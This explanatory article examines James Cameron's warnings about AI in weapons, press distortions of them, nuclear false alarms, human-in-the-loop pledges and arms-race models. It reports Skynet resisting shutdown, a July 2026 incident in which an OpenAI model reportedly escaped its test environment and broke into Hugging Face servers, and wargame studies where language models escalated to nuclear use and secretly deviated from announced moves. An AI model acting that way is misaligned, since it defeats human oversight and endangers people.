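# James Cameron's warning of a "Terminator-style apocalypse" from AI in weapons

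## What Cameron said about AI and weapons, and how it was reported

James Cameron is a Canadian film director who made *The Terminator* (1984), *Titanic* (1997) and the *Avatar* series. Since 2023 he has said several times that artificial intelligence is most dangerous in weapons. In August 2025 he told *Rolling Stone* that combining the two still risked a "Terminator-style apocalypse".

In the *Terminator* films, the apocalypse is a nuclear war started by Skynet, a military computer network that the United States has put in control of its strategic defence. In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), a robot from the future explains to the heroine how this happened. *James Cameron tried to warn us* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026), an Associated Press article, quotes the central line: "Human decisions are removed from strategic defense." Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, learns at a geometric rate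 and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August. The authorities panic and order it to shut down, as Red Hot Cyber's *James Cameron* (2025) recounts. Skynet disobeys and attacks Russia to provoke a counterstrike on the United States, and three billion people die. Nobody has to approve the launch, because the planners have already given up what specialists call a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve a given action, such as firing, before a machine can take it.

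### CTV, July 2023

Cameron was in Ottawa on Tuesday 18 July 2023 (the radio station 97X gives the date) to launch a Canadian Geographic exhibit about his deep-sea exploration. Vassy Kapelos, chief political correspondent of the Canadian network CTV, interviewed him mainly about that and brought up AI near the end. Mediaite's *James Cameron Believes AI Can Spark a ‘Nuclear Arms Race’* quotes her question word for word. Kapelos said that *The Terminator* had once seemed a fantasy, but that most of the "so-called godfathers of AI", the senior researchers behind the current technology, now thought human extinction was a possible risk. She asked whether he shared their concern.

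Cameron said he "absolutely" shared the concerns about AI, and added the line that made the headlines: "I warned you guys in 1984, and you didn't listen." 97X treated the line as a joke, and TheWrap's *James Cameron Predicts 'The Equivalent of a Nuclear Arms Race'* treated it as half-joking. Kellman and Bahr think it unlikely that he meant *The Terminator* as a warning, and they repeat the legend that the idea came to him in a fever dream.

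The rest of his answer was more serious. According to CTV News' own report of its interview, *'I warned you guys in 1984,' 'Terminator' filmmaker James Cameron says*, Cameron asked who is building the technology and why. He said a developer who wants profit is "teaching greed", and one who builds for defence is "teaching paranoia". He did not explain how a developer's motive would get into the machine, so his remark is better read as a suspicion about developers than as an account of how AI goes wrong.

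Cameron called the weaponisation of AI "the biggest danger" and predicted "the equivalent of a nuclear arms race with AI". The race would escalate because each side would reason that if it held back, "the other guys are for sure going to build it". He pictured it ending in a combat theatre where computers did all the fighting, too fast for people to intercede and with no ability to de-escalate. He was describing a war between autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action.

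CTV News and Mediaite stop quoting there, but TheWrap includes the sentences that followed, in which Cameron said he feared such a war could escalate to nuclear warfare. When that is possible, he said, "de-escalation is the name of the game", which requires somebody to call a pause, and "the AIs will not". Cameron had therefore voiced his nuclear fear two years before the *Rolling Stone* interview, although in 2023 he described the danger as starting with machines fighting on a battlefield and escalating from there.

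In the same conversation, Cameron dismissed machine-written scripts as "word salad", and The Blaze's *James Cameron explains how a 'Terminator-style apocalypse' could happen* reports that he had said humans would stay superior to AI until it could think on as little electricity as a brain uses, instead of needing an "acre of processors". These views are compatible with his warning, which required only that computers be faster than soldiers, not wiser.

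Even then, some of the coverage was slightly inaccurate. Mediaite opened its article by reporting that Cameron had called *The Terminator* closer to reality than ever before, but nothing he says in the quotes that follow amounts to that. TheWrap credited AI experts with the view that weaponisation is the biggest threat, but Kapelos had cited the experts only on extinction, and the point about weapons was Cameron's own. A later web article, *I warned you in 1984 and no one listened*, misquoted "the weaponization of AI is the biggest danger" as "the militarization of AI is the greatest danger we face".

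### The video message of 2024

Kellman and Bahr close their article with another remark of Cameron's, that "the Skynet problem" is "an actual thing". They date it to a 2024 video but do not name the occasion. It was probably the message he recorded for the AI+Robotics Summit, which took place in Washington on 23 October 2024 (Wolters 2024, *James Cameron*). The year, medium and subject all fit, and the Italian site beppegrillo.it reports that he brought up Skynet in that message. However, no published account places the exact sentence there.

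The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American organisation that works on AI and national security, hosted the summit. The event was meant to develop a national strategy for leadership in AI-enabled robotics, so Cameron's audience generally wanted more robots sooner. Cameron himself had joined the board of the AI company Stability AI a month earlier.

*The Father of the Terminator Speaks Out* (Poole, 2024), a blog post written two days later, gives the most detailed account of what Cameron said about weapons. Most of it is paraphrase, so the outline is more reliable than the wording. Cameron started with the drones over Ukraine, some military and some ordinary consumer models. People operate these remotely, and a soldier still decides whether to strike. He then asked what would happen once machines had what he called "kill authority".

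Part of his answer was about responsibility. In an army, many people share the moral burden of killing. The soldier who pulls the trigger can cite superiors' orders as justification, and the superiors have their own justifications. With an autonomous robot, it is unclear who carries the burden, or who answers for it when the robot kills the wrong people. Cameron had not raised this point with CTV.

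The other part returned to the arms race and explained what drives it. Cameron argued that some adversaries will have fewer scruples about autonomous weapons and will adopt them sooner, which puts a more careful country at a disadvantage and may push it into compromises it would rather not make. In June 2026 the Special Competitive Studies Project (2026) posted a clip from its robotics summit, with a caption summarising his estimate of how long it would take somebody to attach artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human intelligence) to a weapon once it exists. He said about ten minutes after an adversary does it first. That is a figure of speech more than a forecast, but it shows he thinks a government that would never arm such a system on its own initiative would do it in response. Neither account has him discussing the evidence on whether states are in such a race.

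He also doubted that good values could make an armed machine safe. Poole quotes him as saying that such an intelligence "will be good to the extent that we are good", and he thought the same was true of its capacity for evil. Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid robots to harm people, did not reassure him, because human societies make exceptions to such rules every day in the name of justice, war or security. A weapon built to kill on command is one such exception. Even so, he told the summit that he was "bullish on AI" but "not so keen" on artificial general intelligence.

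### *Rolling Stone*, August 2025

Cameron gave his warning of a "Terminator-style apocalypse" in an interview about the atomic bomb. Charles Pellegrino, who had advised him on *Titanic* and *Avatar*, had just published *Ghosts of Hiroshima*, based on years of forensic archaeology and interviews with more than 200 survivors, and 6 August was the 80th anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. Cameron intended to film the book. In *James Cameron Talks ‘Ghosts of Hiroshima’* (Salazar, 2025), an interview from the same week, he describes the promise behind the project, which he made to Tsutomu Yamaguchi, an engineer who survived both the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs, shortly before Yamaguchi died in 2010. The promise did not settle when he would make the film, and by November he was explaining the announcement as a way to help the book, according to World of Reel's *James Cameron Says He Only Announced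 Ghosts of Hiroshima to Sell Books* (2025).

He was also working that week with the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group that tries to reduce nuclear dangers. NTI's *Hollywood Voices Sound Alarm on Nuclear Threat* records that on 3 August he spent an hour in public conversation with NTI's chief executive, the former US energy secretary Ernest Moniz, moderated by Christiane Amanpour of CNN. He then signed the group's Critical Mass pledge, which NTI's *Cultural Leaders Call Out Rising Nuclear Risks 80 Years After Hiroshima* (2025) announced on the anniversary. He told Salazar that the world was in as much peril as at the peak of the Cold War. There were some 12,000 warheads in nine countries, far fewer than the more than 60,000 that existed in the year he made the first *Terminator*, but with governments threatening one another, a simple mistake could still lead to a full-scale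 nuclear exchange.

Cameron was probably thinking of nuclear missiles when he spoke of a Terminator-style apocalypse, though readers who know the series for its killer robots may imagine robots. He told Salazar that *Terminator 2* "is about nuclear war", and that images from John Hersey's book on Hiroshima, which he had read at about high-school age, had gone into both of his *Terminator* films.

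*Rolling Stone* raised the subject. The Blaze reports that the conversation had turned to nuclear disarmament when the magazine asked Cameron how AI, combined with powerful weapons, could bring about the end of the world. Outside the magazine, the longest text of his reply is in *Entertainment Weekly*'s *James Cameron warns of ‘Terminator-style apocalypse’ as AI and weapons systems converge* (Bucksbaum, 2025). The Daily Beast's *James Cameron Says AI May Cause ‘Terminator-Style’ Nuclear Apocalypse* includes two short phrases that the *Entertainment Weekly* article omits.

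Cameron begins with "Look, I mean", as if thinking aloud, and then says, "I do think there's still a danger of a *Terminator*-style apocalypse". "Still" implies that the danger is old and has not gone away, but he gives no date or probability. He says the danger arises where people combine AI with weapons, "even up to the level of nuclear weapon systems", and he specifically mentions the nuclear counterstrike, a state's nuclear launch in response to an attack.

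His reason is that operations move so quickly, and the decision windows are so short, that "it would take a superintelligence to be able to process it". A decision window is the time between a warning and the last moment when a response is still possible. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. Cameron did not spell out the next step, but he probably meant that people will not keep up, so armed forces will be tempted to hand the decision to a machine that can. He did not say they should, and he added that "maybe we'll be smart and keep a human in the loop". He considered keeping a person involved the smart choice, but was unsure whether anyone would make it.

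Cameron then found fault with that course too. He said humans are fallible, and their mistakes have already brought the world "right on the brink of international incidents" that might have ended in nuclear war. Either a machine in charge or a frightened officer with a few minutes to think could start a war nobody wanted. Cameron did not resolve this dilemma, and his answer in The Daily Beast's text ends with "So I don't know." He also gave no argument that short decision windows make nuclear war more likely.

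He then described a "cusp in human development", at which three existential threats are peaking together: damage to the climate and the natural world, nuclear weapons, and superintelligence. Almost at once he qualified the last of these, saying "Maybe the superintelligence is the answer" but adding that he was "not predicting that". In The Blaze's summary of his speculation, an AI might want to get rid of nuclear weapons because their electromagnetic pulses disrupt data networks. It might treat humanity like an 80-year-old whose family takes away his car keys to keep him alive. It might also conclude that DNA is the best technology on the planet and set about restoring nature.

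Cameron also complained that people "make a little too much" of his having predicted that AI would be bad, especially in connection with nuclear weapons. He said a superintelligence might help, or somebody might put it in charge of missile defence because it reacts faster than people can, and added, "Who knows?" Few reports other than Bucksbaum's include his complaint.

This statement is more hesitant than the CTV interview. In the passages in circulation, Cameron doesn't mention the arms race or call weaponisation the biggest danger. He does admit that a human in the loop may also fail, which he did not say in the CTV interview.

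### What the coverage changed

Few of the outlets that reported the interview included Cameron's hesitation. Far Out's *James Cameron is now nervous that 'The Terminator' could come true* quoted both of his admissions that he did not know. GamesRadar's *James Cameron thinks AI "superintelligence" is one of three "existential threats"* and Bucksbaum both left out "So I don't know", so in their versions the passage ends on nuclear war and sounds much more certain than the original.

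The New Daily's *Cameron warns of ‘Terminator-style apocalypse’* (2025) went further and reported him as saying that the world is "on the brink" of such an apocalypse if AI gets access to weapons. Cameron did use the word "brink", but about past accidents and human mistakes. The headline of GeekTyrant's *James Cameron Warns That a Real-Life Terminator-Style AI Apocalypse Could Be Closer* ended with "than we think", which he did not say either. His closing remark that "we could be entering that world as we speak" gives both reports slight support, but he was referring to a world in which superintelligence might turn out to be either a help or a weapon.

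Another group of claims has no support at all. Red Hot Cyber wrote that Cameron urged world leaders to set strict rules and act immediately, and LatestLY's *James Cameron Warns AI Used in Nuclear Systems Could Trigger Terminator-Style Apocalypse* said he was alerting them not to bring AI into the military. In the answer as other outlets quote it, he addresses no leaders and proposes no rules. The closest he comes to a recommendation is the hope that "we'll be smart". Red Hot Cyber also wrote that he cited a Stanford University survey in which 36% of AI researchers thought a "nuclear-level catastrophe" possible, but he mentions no survey in the quoted answer.

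Two outlets reversed his argument. ITC.ua's *James Cameron considers AI to be one of the three existential threats* said he saw an increasing need for superintelligence in war, and Particle.news' *James Cameron Warns Weaponized AI Could Trigger ‘Terminator’-Style Apocalypse* said he warned of nuclear errors "without superintelligent oversight". The mistake is understandable, because "It would take a superintelligence" can sound like a request when read alone, and he did say later that superintelligence might be the answer. But he was then talking about all three threats together, and he refused to predict that it would be. On weapons, he called keeping a human involved the smart option.

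Better newspapers changed the warning in subtler ways. In *The Guardian*, *Film director fears AI could lead to real-life Terminator dystopia* (Shoard, 2025) presented it as a warning about a global arms race and AI "used with nihilistic intent". The arms race comes from the CTV interview, but neither interview mentions nihilism. The phrase also misses the most uncomfortable part of Cameron's reasoning, that speed and an error could cause a catastrophe without anyone intending harm.

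Cameron's CTV remarks were quoted again in July 2026, after an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face, on a date people began to call "Skynet Day". Kellman and Bahr, writing about the incident, put "the biggest danger" directly next to "You have no ability to de-escalate". In 2023, Cameron had said several sentences between the two, and the second had applied only to a battle that computers were already fighting by themselves.

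## The nuclear argument: minutes to decide and fallible people

Cameron's argument in *Rolling Stone* depends on four claims: the decision window is very short, only a machine could keep up, states will therefore be tempted to let the machine decide, and a human in the loop would help but can also make mistakes.

### The time budget of a missile attack

The short decision window comes from launch on warning, the practice of firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an incoming attack, before any warhead has landed. Missiles in silos cannot move, so an enemy knows where to aim, and a government that waits for the explosions may lose its missiles.

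A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. Satellites detect the heat of its exhaust within about a minute of launch. Officers at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks, then have a few minutes to judge whether the signal is real. Ground radars provide a separate check, but only once the missiles have climbed above the horizon, roughly ten minutes or more into the flight. Meanwhile, staff have to find the president, connect him to his advisers and explain the options. If he orders a launch, sending and authenticating the order takes a few more minutes, and the missiles must be clear of their silos before the warheads arrive. That leaves him about ten minutes to decide, or less if any step is slow. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide.

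A missile from a submarine near the coast could reach Washington in 10 to 15 minutes, possibly less. Assessment and transmission would take up nearly all of that time, and the president might be dead before the call ended.

Cameron is therefore right that the window is short, but the flight time is a deadline only for a government that wants to fire its silo missiles before they are hit. Submarines at sea are very hard to find, and they carry most of the warheads the United States has deployed on missiles. Britain keeps its whole nuclear force on submarines, and each new prime minister writes letters telling the submarine commanders what to do if an attack destroys the government. The Biden administration stated in its 2022 nuclear review that the United States could launch while under attack but did not rely on doing so. A president who doubts an alarm can wait to see whether any warheads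 explode and still retaliate.

This objection is strong, but it applies to some countries more than others. Waiting works only if someone with the authority to order a launch survives and can still reach the submarines. Russia depends more on land-based missiles than the United States does, and its published doctrine lists reliable data on a missile launch against it as one of the conditions for using nuclear weapons. Policy creates much of the time pressure, but some governments would find that policy hard to give up.

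### What a faster machine would change

The claim that it would take a superintelligence to process the information is much weaker. Ordinary computers have turned sensor signals into missile tracks since the Cold War. The people in charge have to decide whether the alarm is real and how to respond. Judging whether it is real depends on evidence that may not exist yet, because the radars have not detected anything. Planners have prepared the possible responses years in advance, and choosing among them is a political and moral decision that more computing power would not settle.

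Specialists disagree about whether faster software would help. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) argues that cutting the time and steps needed to launch can give leaders more time to weigh ambiguous information. Better automation in early warning might also reduce false alarms. In his 2026 speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball instead expects faster processing to raise the tempo of operations and reduce human oversight of both the key decisions and the plans behind them. Either could happen, because a government whose software saves three minutes of assessment could give that time to the president or plan to fire three minutes sooner.

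States have been tempted to automate. Soviet engineers built Perimeter, known in the West as the Dead Hand, to guarantee retaliation if an American strike killed the leadership. It entered service in 1985. According to former Soviet officers and Western researchers, leaders would switch it on in a crisis. It would then monitor for signs of nuclear explosions, such as ground shocks and radiation, and check whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If it detected explosions and the links were dead, authority would pass to a small crew in a deep bunker. They could launch command rockets, which would fly over the country and radio firing orders to the nuclear missiles below.

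In most accounts, Perimeter kept people in the loop. Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. A Russian general said in 2011 that the system was still on duty, though outsiders do not know how Russia has changed it since. Perimeter also complicates Cameron's argument, because it was supposed to make a hasty launch less necessary. A leader who knew that retaliation would follow even after his death could wait out a doubtful alarm.

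An American version of the idea appeared in 2019, when the defence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an AI-based system with responses decided in advance. They gave the same reason as Cameron, that new weapons were leaving a president too little time to decide. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, wanted AI almost everywhere else in the armed forces but publicly opposed using it in nuclear command and control. The temptation to automate the decision is real, but no state is publicly known to have given a machine the whole decision.

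### Four false alarms

Cameron based his doubt about keeping a human in the loop on past mistakes that nearly led to war. The best-known false alarms are a good test of that doubt because both people and machines played a part in them.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command plane took off, the latter without the president. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and concluded within about six minutes that the attack was not real. Data from a simulated attack had got into the live warning system.

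On 3 June 1980 the screens showed incoming missiles again, but the totals kept jumping and different command posts saw different numbers. Bomber crews started their engines. Within minutes, duty officers found that the sensors had detected no launches. The fault recurred three days later, and engineers traced it to a failed computer chip, worth less than a dollar, in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to the other posts.

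During one of these alarms (accounts differ about which), Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, took a call in the middle of the night. His military aide told him that more than 200 missiles were on their way, and then that the number was 2,200. Brzezinski was about to phone Carter when the aide called again to say that the other warning systems showed nothing.

The Soviet case is the most famous. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system reported one American missile launch, then four more. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov had minutes to advise his superiors and told them it was a malfunction. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed any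 launch. He could not be certain at the time, but he was right. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds, which the system registered as rocket exhaust.

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators saw a rocket rise off Norway on what looked like the path of a missile from an American submarine. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but nobody had told the radar crew. President Boris Yeltsin opened communications through his nuclear briefcase and consulted his military chiefs. Within minutes the operators could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Some specialists doubt that Russia came anywhere near launching a nuclear attack.

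Human error contributed to the false alarms of 1979, when exercise data reached the live system, and 1995, when notice of a rocket launch went astray. The 1980 alarm came from a failed chip, and the 1983 alarm from a satellite system that registered sunlight as a missile. But people ended all four alarms, mostly by comparing one source with another or by noticing that the apparent attack made no sense, so these cases are poor evidence against human judgement.

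It also doesn't prove that people will always catch the mistake. The known false alarms are bound to look reassuring, because historians could hardly have studied one that ended in nuclear war. Petrov assumed that a real attack would be massive, so he could have missed a small strike on the leadership. He also thought his civilian training had made a difference, and that another officer might have passed the warning on as genuine. Even then, his superiors would have had to decide how to respond, so he was not the only person between the computer and a war.

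### How much an alarm proves

An invented example shows why the officers' doubts were reasonable. Suppose that at a given moment the chance of a real attack is 1 in 100,000. A sensor catches 99% of real attacks, and when there is no attack it gives a false alarm 0.1% of the time. It sounds. The chance that an attack is under way is:

(0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098, or about 1%.

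Out of 10 million such moments, 100 would involve a real attack, and the sensor would catch 99 of them. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms. Even though the sensor is very accurate, nearly all its alarms would be false because attacks are so rare.

Suppose next that a second sensor is just as good and fails for unrelated reasons. If it also sounds, the chance of a real attack rises to about 91%. If it stays silent, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000. Officers made roughly this check in 1979 and 1980. It works only if the two sensors do not share a fault, as two screens fed by the same broken chip would.

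The starting estimate matters just as much. In a severe crisis, a leader might put the chance of an attack at 1 in 100 before any alarm. A single alarm from the same sensor would then mean a real attack about 91% of the time. The same malfunction would be far more dangerous during such a crisis, because the people watching would have good reason to believe it.

A computer that processed the same readings faster would not change the 1% chance that a lone alarm is real. To raise that chance to 50% in the original example, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000. AI might help, but it would be hard to prove that it had. Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a research school in Singapore, point out in *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* that nuclear command offers little training data and few benchmarks. A system that does well in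 simulations may struggle in real operations.

### When approval becomes a formality

A person can stop a false alarm only if they are willing to question the machine's output. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine even when there are reasons to doubt it, makes that less likely. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* takes the Petrov incident as a sign that existing automation already creates this risk. Petrov resisted it, but an officer with a high-confidence warning on the screen and a few minutes to respond could easily approve the computer's assessment. Keeping a human in the loop would then add almost no protection against a false alarm.

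It is less clear how strong automation bias is among soldiers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found that the military group was less susceptible and had better calibrated views of AI. The study, which presents this as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, suggests that training helps. That counts against the idea that soldiers will simply obey a screen, but a nuclear warning centre is a harsher setting than an experiment, and nobody has practised on a real attack. The study also warns that reducing automation bias does not automatically fix the opposite fault, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice when they should take it. The danger also extends beyond the operator, because senior commanders may choose to rely on a flawed system.

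*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a Pentagon strategy for connecting sensors and commanders across the armed services, in which AI sorts and analyses the incoming information. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and control. The AI is for analysis, not for launching weapons. Even so, software that merged satellite and radar data into a single assessment could prevent officers from making the comparison that exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, unless they could still see each source separately.

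### What governments have promised

Most nuclear-armed states have promised to keep a person in charge of the final decision. In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was a political statement with no means of verification.

The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, lists similar statements from Britain, France, Russia, India and Pakistan, but none from Israel or North Korea. The United States has gone further than the statement Biden agreed with Xi. Its 2022 nuclear review promised a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use, and the Trump administration reaffirmed the policy in May 2026. In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress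 also made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out the president's nuclear decisions.

These promises rule out a machine that orders a launch by itself, but they put far fewer limits on one that tells people an attack is coming. Under the wording Biden and Xi agreed, AI could detect the missiles, estimate how likely the attack was to be real and recommend a response, so long as a person made the decision. The American phrase about "informing" the president goes further, but it does not specify how much checking the person must do. Encode, a campaign group, welcomed the law in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, which describes it as allowing AI in early warning and strategic communications. The US military already uses AI for analysis. Kimball quotes the commander of American nuclear forces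 as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission, helping it interpret vast amounts of data.

Mexico tried to get broader language through the United Nations. In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, a resolution the General Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025, member states demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, including any that use AI. They urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies ensuring that such systems would not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The preamble mentions shortened windows for action and response, which is close to Cameron's worry. The resolution is not legally binding.

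The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

None of the opponents that explained their position argued for letting a machine launch nuclear weapons. France, speaking also for Britain and the United States, objected in its *Explanation of vote* (2025) that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, and repeated the three governments' promise of human control. The preamble mentions benefits, but only for disarmament and its verification. Russia's delegate, in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), called the initiative premature because states had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control"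 meant. Russia wanted the subject discussed mainly among nuclear-armed states, as part of wider talks on strategic stability.

According to RSIS, part of Pakistan's complaint was that the resolution was too narrow and left out nuclear risks from AI beyond command systems. Japan also abstained, asking for a better balance between risks and opportunities. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Switzerland voted yes but thought the text neglected what human control specifically requires for nuclear weapons, and might overstate the risk by implying that AI errors could directly cause nuclear incidents.

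Some of these objections are fair. "Human control" is vague, and AI that reduced false alarms would be welcome. But Britain, France and the United States had already promised human involvement in everything critical to informing a nuclear decision, which is nearly as broad as what Mexico proposed. Mennesson and Harjani suspect that those three countries and Russia wanted to keep even a non-binding resolution from creating expectations about their conduct. That seems a better explanation of the vote than a wish to automate launches.

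Governments made little further progress in 2026. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired early in the year. In the spring, members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty met to review it, and several complained that the first draft of the conference's final document did too little about AI in nuclear command, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*. The final draft no longer contained any language on AI. InDepthNews reports that only Russia had opposed it in earlier versions. The conference ended on 22 May without agreement, which Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, attribute mainly to a dispute between the United States and Iran.

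In July the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on putting the human-in-the-loop principle into practice. On 4 December, at a UN conference, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

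## The arms race argument: combat too fast for people to stop

In his 2023 warning to CTV, Cameron claimed that each side will build military AI because it expects the other to, and that once machines fight machines, events will move too quickly for anybody to stop them. Either claim could be true without the other. Two countries could race to build weapons that people still control, and a country with no rival pushing it could still field weapons too fast to control.

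### Why both sides might build

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide, gives a simple model of the arms race. Suppose states A and B must each decide whether to build autonomous weapons or hold back, without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. Higher is better, and the numbers are invented.

| | B holds back | B builds |
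|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by building. If B builds, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by building. A does better by building either way, and so does B. Both therefore build and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Cameron's version needs only the right-hand column, because he was sure that "the other guys" would build. His conclusion holds as long as falling behind is worse for A than racing, but it depends heavily on his certainty about the other guys.

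Arming alone might be worth only 2.5 if inspectors would probably catch a state that armed in secret, or if its generals expected the new weapons to malfunction. Each state then does best by copying the other. Mutual restraint can last, but it takes trust. A should still build if it thinks the chance of B building is more than one in three. An agreement with inspections helps by lowering A's estimate of that chance. If both sides feared accidents so much that arming together was worth only 0.5, A would hold back even if it were certain that B would build.

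So a race is not inevitable, but verification is harder for AI than for missiles. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that waits for a person's approval may look identical to one that does not, and a software update can turn one into the other.

### The market crash of 6 May 2010

The US stock market crash of 6 May 2010 is an example of what can happen when fast programs react to one another. That afternoon, an American investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by trading volume and ignored the price. High-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the first program sold faster. In one 14-second stretch, the high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding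 only about 200 more than before. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points on the day, or about 9%.

At 2:45:28 p.m. the Chicago exchange's computers automatically stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then recovered. Some individual shares kept trading at absurd prices for several more minutes, a few for as little as one cent, and the exchanges later cancelled the worst of those trades. Researchers still argue about how much the one large sale contributed to the crash, but nobody had intended a crash, and each program had followed its own rules.

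Cameron's battle of computers could start the same way. One side's drones might treat a movement as an attack and respond, and the other side's software might treat the response as an attack, before either commander knew a fight had begun. In the market, all the orders for those contracts went through one exchange, which could stop everybody at once. Hostile armies have no equivalent. A government can order its own machines to stop, but they would be exposed while the enemy's kept firing, and nobody could undo the casualties.

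### Scharre's "flash war" and the replies to it

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, drew this comparison before Cameron's interview. In his 2018 book *Army of None* he calls the result a "flash war", and his argument doesn't require the machines to have ambitions of their own. Neither army can test how its weapons will interact with the enemy's, because neither will share its software. Mistakes could also spread further than a soldier's would, since every weapon running the same program may make the same error at once.

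He is more sceptical about Cameron's prediction of an arms race. In a 2021 article he argued that military AI did not meet the usual definition of one, partly because spending on it was modest. He worried more that competition would make armed forces skimp on testing.

Critics of the flash-war idea reply that armies are slower than markets. A sell order takes a fraction of a second, but drones need time to reach their targets and eventually run out of ammunition, so leaders would probably have time to intervene between a clash and a war. (This argument is less reassuring for cyberattacks.) Commanders also have little reason to want weapons that might start a war without them.

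Some evidence also suggests that losing machines provokes people less than losing soldiers. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran war games with national security professionals, who retaliated less when the enemy shot down a drone than when it shot down a crewed aircraft. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike because he thought the likely deaths would be disproportionate.

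These replies are reasons to think a clash between machines is less likely to grow into a major war by itself. They are weaker if the leaders who are supposed to intervene depend on similar software to find out what happened. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current AI could speed up an escalation spiral and overwhelm decision-makers with information during a crisis. People would still make the decisions, but hurriedly and badly. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, treats the danger as having already arisen between nuclear powers.

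### Language models as wartime leaders

Several experiments have put language models, the technology behind chatbots, in charge of imaginary countries. In an early one, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), one model at a time played all eight national leaders over 14 turns. On each turn the leaders chose from 27 actions, from trade agreements to a nuclear strike. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated to some degree, often suddenly. The nations they played tended to build up arms against one another and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old.

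In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two rival nuclear powers through 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both leaders announced an intended action and then privately chose an actual one, which could differ from the announced one. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more violent one, and only the side that had made the choice was told it was an accident.

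In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for a battlefield. Both sides made nuclear threats or gestures in 95% of games too, and King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the figure in that milder sense. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and accidents escalated two lesser choices by GPT-5.2 to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After one side took a nuclear step, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

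The games are weaker support than they appear for Cameron's line that the AIs will not call a pause, because the rules rewarded escalation. The side that escalated more gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Results also varied by model. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear posturing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. The deadline was a known final turn, so the model was gambling to avoid defeat and still had plenty of time to think. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

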